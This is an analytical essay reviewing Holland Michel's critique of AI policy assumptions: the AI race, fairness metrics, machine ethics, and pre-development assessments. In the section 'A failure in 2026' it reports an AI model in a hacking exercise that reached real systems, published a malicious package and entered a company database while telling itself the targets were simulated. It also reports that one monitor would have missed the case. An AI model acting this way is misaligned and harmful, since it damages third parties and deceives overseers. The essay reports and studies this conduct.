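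This supports Holland Michel only in part. Blumenthal did set aside the idea of slowing down, but he blamed a commercial rush at home, not China. The idea also had supporters among the witnesses, since Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had signed a public call for a pause. Leach doesn't count how often each belief occurred, and gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another, so the industry's share of them is uncertain.

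Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, reach a similar conclusion from 31 texts by prominent commentators on technology, most of them from the year after ChatGPT's release. They argue that both enthusiasts and people who predict catastrophe describe the future in ways that reduce the space for democratic choice. They chose the texts for their prominence and examined what the texts imply, but they did not study readers and so cannot show whether anyone came to feel that the choice was gone.

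Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* is more informative about the part that companies played. Its account begins in 2017, when China announced that it aimed to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The next year Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 opponents of a Californian bill that required safety tests for powerful models warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". In its advice to the Trump administration on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to argue for every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

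The plan, published in July 2025, opens by stating that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in ...". It calls for the government to remove regulatory barriers, discourage state laws on AI and buy AI faster, above all for the military. Holland Michel had to piece together the race assumption from footnotes to many strategies, but two years later the United States, the leading AI power, announced it as policy.

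Transformer's examples fit Holland Michel's claim that the assumption serves a narrow set of interests, but companies can also profit from a true assumption. The examples are not fully independent support for his claim, because much of the Transformer article comes from a forthcoming paper co-written by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Holland Michel's chapter cites a 2018 article on the AI race by Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave.

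### The case that the race is real

Anthropic argues that it would be dangerous for democracies to fall behind in AI. Dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and those people can refuse. Powerful AI may remove that limit. It may also change the military balance, because a government could deploy a new capability within weeks. Anthropic believes the countries that build the best systems will shape the rules for everyone else, and wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

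Its proposed method is to deny China advanced computer chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee, said that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor in whether China could close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and would gain from such controls, which is a reason to check its argument but not to dismiss it.

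Anthropic concedes two of Holland Michel's points. It says the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. It also expects close competition to push companies into releasing models without prudent safety measures, and to make governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. But Holland Michel wants governments to stop thinking of AI as a race, while Anthropic wants one side to get far enough ahead that it can be careful without losing its lead.

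Observers disagree about whether China is running the same race. Transformer reports that the country's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI plan, never mentions AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The latest five-year plan says only that China will "explore development paths" towards general AI. This suggests that Americans who think China is rushing to build AGI are wrong. But this evidence comes from official documents and has the weakness already noted in Holland Michel's evidence. A government with secret ambitions would leave them out of a published plan. China could also gain a military or economic lead by using AI widely, without aiming at AGI.

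Ferguson accepts that the race is real but rejects running faster as the answer. He compares the present to the years after 1945, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. An American lead may frighten China into acting before the gap grows, for instance by taking control of the trade of Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips. He therefore wants arms control, like the agreements Washington and Moscow eventually negotiated for nuclear weapons. If he is right, a government that believes in the race can still have good reason to seek an agreement to slow it. Holland Michel's chapter leaves out this possibility. Similarly, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Some critics called them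 naive about China.

### Two tests of restraint in 2026

Holland Michel gave one example of a race damaging international cooperation, from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. He wrote that its members had failed to agree on binding rules for autonomous weapons partly because some states feared for their own technological capacity, but he cited no document for that motive.

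The treaty's members held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that diplomats already doubted the outcome two months earlier because of American and Russian opposition. By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text.

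Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that the original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Its supporters gave up one phrase after another to win over Russia and the United States. At about 2 a.m. on the last day, they were offering to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words too. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. The 128 countries will keep talking until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

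So the talks are still stalled, as Holland Michel said, but the cause is less clear. Løvold reports which words Russia rejected but not why, and the head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. Fear of falling behind does not stop most governments from wanting binding rules, as the 98 states show, although many of those states have no prospect of leading in autonomous weapons and would give up little by accepting them.

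The other test comes from a company, Anthropic, whose chief executive announced on 30 November 2026 that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well it does what its developers intend. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident had prompted the delay. American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to an estimate by the chief executive that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Six weeks is 12 to 23 per cent of such a lead.

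The delay shows that a competitor can slow down without waiting for the others, at least when it is ahead. It does not show that the company's leaders have given up the race. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He supports American limits on chip exports to China, and welcomes a new hotline on which the two governments can report AI incidents to each other. He also wants Congress to set speed limits, which would bind American companies that are unwilling to delay for six weeks voluntarily.

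## Arguments from principle: ethical AI and the proposed assessment

Anthropic put off training its next model partly because its leaders think that engineers, given time, can make a model behave better. The last of the four assumptions Holland Michel examines goes further, holding that engineers can encode ethical principles into AI. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) shows how common this outlook was. Of the 21 major guidelines it reviewed, 17 called for privacy, and the same number called for accountability and for fairness. Engineers had developed technical fixes for all three values, or could do so. Almost all the guidelines suggested that technical solutions existed, but only two explained any.

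Holland Michel makes three separate claims against the assumption:

- **Technical:** nobody can assure that AI is explainable, unbiased and reliable, and audits are too immature to check.
- **Conceptual:** ethics ceases to be ethics when engineers turn it into numbers, so a machine can offer only "an illusion of ethical behaviour".
- **Institutional:** an unfair or secretive organisation or state is unlikely to produce fair AI, however good the software.

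Holland Michel supports the technical claim with studies and test reports, and the conceptual claim mainly with essays by other critics. He supports the institutional claim almost entirely by reasoning. His footnotes document related points, such as how bias enters at every stage of development, but he cites no study that compares the AI of fair and unfair organisations.

### What engineers can assure

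Explainability is the degree to which people can understand why an AI system gave a particular output. Holland Michel calls explainable deep learning an open research problem, "perhaps even a mathematical impossibility". He has good evidence that the problem is open, but he cites only one theoretical paper and a blog article for the suggestion that it is impossible. Some systems are also hard to explain for commercial rather than mathematical reasons. Epic's first sepsis program, for example, used a formula simple enough for a statistician to read, but it was proprietary.

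Bias is easier to test. Holland Michel denies that anyone can express fairness in "concrete, testable numerical metrics", but several such metrics exist. The trouble is that they conflict, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered scores that estimate the probability that, for example, a defendant will reoffend, and set three conditions for treating two groups fairly:

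- Among people with a score of 0.3, 30 per cent of each group go on to reoffend, and likewise for every other score. This is called calibration.
- People who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

Scores can meet all three conditions only if they predict perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. A little algebra shows why. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, y their average score, and x the average score of everyone else in the group. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to p:

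p·y + (1 − p)·x = p, so x = p(1 − y)/(1 − p)

Suppose reoffenders have an average score of 0.6 in both groups. If 20 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second reoffend, the people who don't reoffend average 0.1 in the first group and 0.4 in the second, so their scores are on average four times as high in the second group.

This dispute arose over COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts. Critics showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones, and its defenders replied that the scores were calibrated. Both sides could be right, and a court can't calculate which kind of unfairness is worse, so somebody has to decide. This is better support for Holland Michel's counterpoint than his own claim that nobody can measure fairness. But Kleinberg and colleagues point out that human decision-makers face the same conflict, so a government can't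 escape it by not using the software.

Holland Michel is right that no finite set of tests can guarantee how a system will behave in a changing world. Nobody can guarantee this for a new drug or a human driver either. Regulators accept both based on measured failure rates, and Waymo's crash record shows that they can sometimes do the same for AI. Holland Michel also objected to the EU's draft AI law because it required test data to be "free of errors and complete". The final law requires this only "to the best extent possible".

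Holland Michel describes the arrangements for outside audits as skeletal, and adds that organisations have little obligation to act on what auditors find. He wants governments to stop presenting audits and explainability as complete solutions, without abandoning them.

### Can a machine be ethical?

The conceptual claim would stand even if engineers solved all these problems. Holland Michel reasons that human ethics involves ambiguity, while a computer follows mathematically defined steps. He concludes that the computer's good behaviour is mimicry, which "could fail at the first contact with something unexpected".

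This conflates two claims, that machine ethics is not genuine and that it is fragile. The argument from mathematics doesn't establish the first claim. Scientists can also describe brain activity in numbers, and few conclude that human ethics is an illusion. Holland Michel would need to say what else a machine lacks, such as concern for other people, and show that ethics requires it. The claim that machine ethics is fragile is a prediction, and researchers have begun to test it.

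Developers have also begun to write principles in ordinary prose and train language models on them. OpenAI's document is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is a constitution. Anthropic uses its constitution to generate training data and rank a model's responses, according to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, because rules do not cover every situation. They accept that this sacrifices some "predictability, transparency, and evaluability", which policies on ethical AI tend to require. They also warn that a model's behaviour may not match the document.

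Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested how consistently such models make judgments. They gave nine leading models three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors an industrial site, detects a chemical leak, and must either intervene at once or follow its instructions and wait for a legal review. The researchers counted both choices as defensible and measured only consistency. They described each dilemma in five different wordings and at five levels of severity, and ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times. A coherent agent would ignore the wording and change its decision at most once as the leak got worse.

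No model was coherent in all three jobs. In the worst case, rewording alone changed how often a model took the action by 99 percentage points. A good answer to one wording is therefore weak evidence of how a model will answer another. The result doesn't show that models often do wrong, because we should expect them to waver more where both options are defensible than where one is plainly wrong.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found a similar weakness when they asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. Swapping the order of the options changed the pattern of answers in 26 of 30 sets, although they had turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which might have made the answers more consistent. People are inconsistent too, so if inconsistency made ethics an illusion, much of human ethics would also be an illusion. *Are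 Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that irrelevant emotional context can shift models' moral judgments by over 30 per cent, but it also cites experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls influenced people's judgments.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, are more optimistic. They asked models to list what a good analysis of a dilemma should consider, and found that three leading models captured 84 to 89 per cent of what human experts had listed. But a very small model captured 81 per cent, so the test hardly separates strong models from weak ones. A model may also know which considerations matter without acting on them.

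### A failure in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its models broke into real systems. Each model had been given a hacking exercise and told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database.

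The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Researchers reran the episode from several points with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless.

This is close to the failure Holland Michel predicted, since Anthropic had never tested an exercise with such mixed signals. The case also supports his technical claim. Audits before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe. In July the company had largely accepted the models' stated belief that they were in a simulation, and in September it wrote that it should not have. One type of monitoring program would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the program accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

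However, AI models' conduct can improve. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models.

Someone who cares mainly about results could reply that reliable conduct matters more than whether the ethics behind it is genuine. The constitution leans this way when it puts "ethical practice" ahead of ethical theorising, in a passage that thezvi quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. Holland Michel accepts that autopilots have usefully replaced human judgment, and people don't ask whether autopilots care about the passengers.

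For an official deciding whether to use a system, this reply is largely right. But whether a model's moral reasoning is genuine still matters, because a model that only reproduces patterns from its training data may fail when a case is new. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the difficulty of telling the two apart, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. Conduct is also not yet reliable, so the reply is a better defence of a goal than of today's systems. Holland Michel's point that a person or organisation has to answer for the harm AI does would stand even if AI's conduct were perfect.

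### Unfair institutions

Holland Michel's examples of institutions that are not ready for AI include a predatory lender, a company whose share price depends on being first to market, and a state that criminalises homosexuality. He thinks such institutions are unlikely to build fair systems or correct unfair ones, and that ethical AI may therefore require social reform.

A lender that profits from misleading customers will plausibly use AI to mislead more of them. But the argument doesn't show that fair AI has to wait for a fair society. A court or regulator can force an unfair company to change one product without reforming the rest of it. Fair institutions also make mistakes. The Netherlands has independent courts and a free press, and its government still built a secret system for detecting welfare fraud, which those institutions later stopped.

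### The recommendations

Holland Michel ends with six recommendations. Policymakers should flag assumptions and consider the counterpoints, ask whose interests each assumption serves, and look for alternatives. They should plan for the worst outcomes as well as the best, and broaden their measures of state capacity. Finally, they should assess AI systems before anyone builds them.

This last proposal, which he also calls an ex ante audit, is the most concrete. It would apply when a government considers using AI or funding a company's new application, and an independent body might carry it out. The assessors would ask:

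1. What net benefit can we expect, without counting on a technical breakthrough?
2. What are the risks, both if the system fails and from side effects such as a new dataset that others could steal or abuse?
3. Are the developer and the user capable of making the system safe, fair, transparent and accountable?
4. Can they keep monitoring it, respond to unexpected effects and answer for them?
5. Do its ethical problems have known solutions, or would it rely on unproven technical measures?
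6. Could a solution without AI do the same job with less risk?

### Should failures weigh more than successes?

Earlier in the paper, Holland Michel says that assessors should give failures more weight than successes when judging whether a technology is ready. He argues that policy documents tend to treat expected benefits as equal to harms that have already happened. He also thinks the two differ in scale, since no gain in efficiency from a fraud detector compares with the harm of a wrongful accusation. If there is evidence that a system will increase the risk to some group, he wants further study before anyone uses it or tests it in the real world.

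The rule is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Holland Michel calls it "misleading" to treat risk as something one can weigh against benefit, then asks assessors to weigh the two. He also recommends anticipating failure and success "in equal measure". He may mean that governments should plan equally for both but demand stronger evidence of success, but he doesn't say so.

The main objection is that the rule doesn't count the benefits lost when a project is rejected. A government that follows it approves a project only if the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm multiplied by a weight above 1. If the weight is 2, the government rejects a project with an expected benefit of 100 and an expected harm of 60, and loses an expected net gain of 40. Askell and colleagues make a similar point about their own model, writing that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'", although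 Anthropic earns money when people use the model.

Giving harms extra weight makes sense where officials habitually overestimate benefits, or where the people who bear the harm get none of the gain. Both are common in the cases Holland Michel worries about. But then the weight should depend on the size of the bias or injustice, so it should be smaller for a medical system whose patients both bear the risk and get the benefit.

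### A welfare-fraud detector

Suppose a government plans to screen 1,000,000 benefit recipients, 1 per cent of whom commit fraud. Its system would detect 90 per cent of the fraud and wrongly flag 5 per cent of innocent people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Innocent | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

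About 85 per cent of the people it flags are innocent, because innocent people far outnumber guilty ones. The system is still useful, because it finds 9,000 cases of fraud, whereas officials who checked 58,500 people at random would expect to find 585.

Whether the system has a net benefit depends on what happens to the people it flags. It produces 5.5 wrongful flags for each fraud it finds, so catching one fraud must be worth more than 5.5 times the harm of a wrongful flag, or more than 11 times if harm counts double. A project could pass that test if officials respond to a flag by politely asking for documents, but fail it if they stop payments before asking and a family can't pay the rent.

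The other questions are easier to answer with a real system. The Dutch government had been using a system called SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) since 2014 to combine personal data from various databases and find "unlikely citizen profiles", according to AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (2020). SyRI linked data from many agencies, which is the kind of side effect the assessment covers. The algorithm was secret, so people had little chance to challenge it, and the government would have done badly on transparency and accountability.

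On 5 February 2020 The Hague District Court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. In *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR*, Nazir explains that the system was neither transparent nor controllable, and carried a substantial risk of discrimination because the government used it in so-called problem neighbourhoods. No technical fix would remove the risk of discrimination. If officials use software only in poor areas, all its false alarms fall on poor people, even if it is equally accurate for everyone.

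Without AI, officials could check a random sample, simplify the forms that cause honest mistakes, or compare declared incomes with tax records. Random sampling would find less fraud per check but would spread the burden evenly.

The court ruled on the legislation, so its judgment does not show how many people SyRI wrongly flagged. But it suggests that an honest assessor could have raised the objections to secrecy and linked data before 2014, since they did not depend on results. A government assessing its own project might have approved SyRI anyway, so the independent body that Holland Michel mentions only as a possibility seems essential.

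### What the law requires before development

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, comes close to some of his proposals. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout a system's life and show that it meets the requirements before selling it or putting it into service. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using most such systems. These duties would probably cover a welfare-fraud detector, but they do not yet apply. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

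Even then, nobody will need permission to start building a system, because the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. A developer who wants to sell a high-risk system has to consider risk while designing it, but no official asks at the outset whether the project is worth pursuing or whether something simpler would do. Holland Michel had already criticised the draft Act for regulating finished systems without guiding investment and development.

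The Act does settle the matter in advance for a few uses. For example, it bans most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Holland Michel suggests that this technology may not be worth pursuing at all. The ban covers sale and use, not laboratory research, but it leaves developers little reason to build such systems for employers and schools.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making comes closer to a pre-development assessment. It requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before putting an automated decision system into operation. Under government guidance, they should do this at the start of the design phase and again before launch. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring stricter duties, such as outside review and human involvement in decisions. The assessment therefore begins early enough to change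 a design, but departments assess their own projects, and a high score leads to more safeguards rather than a refusal.
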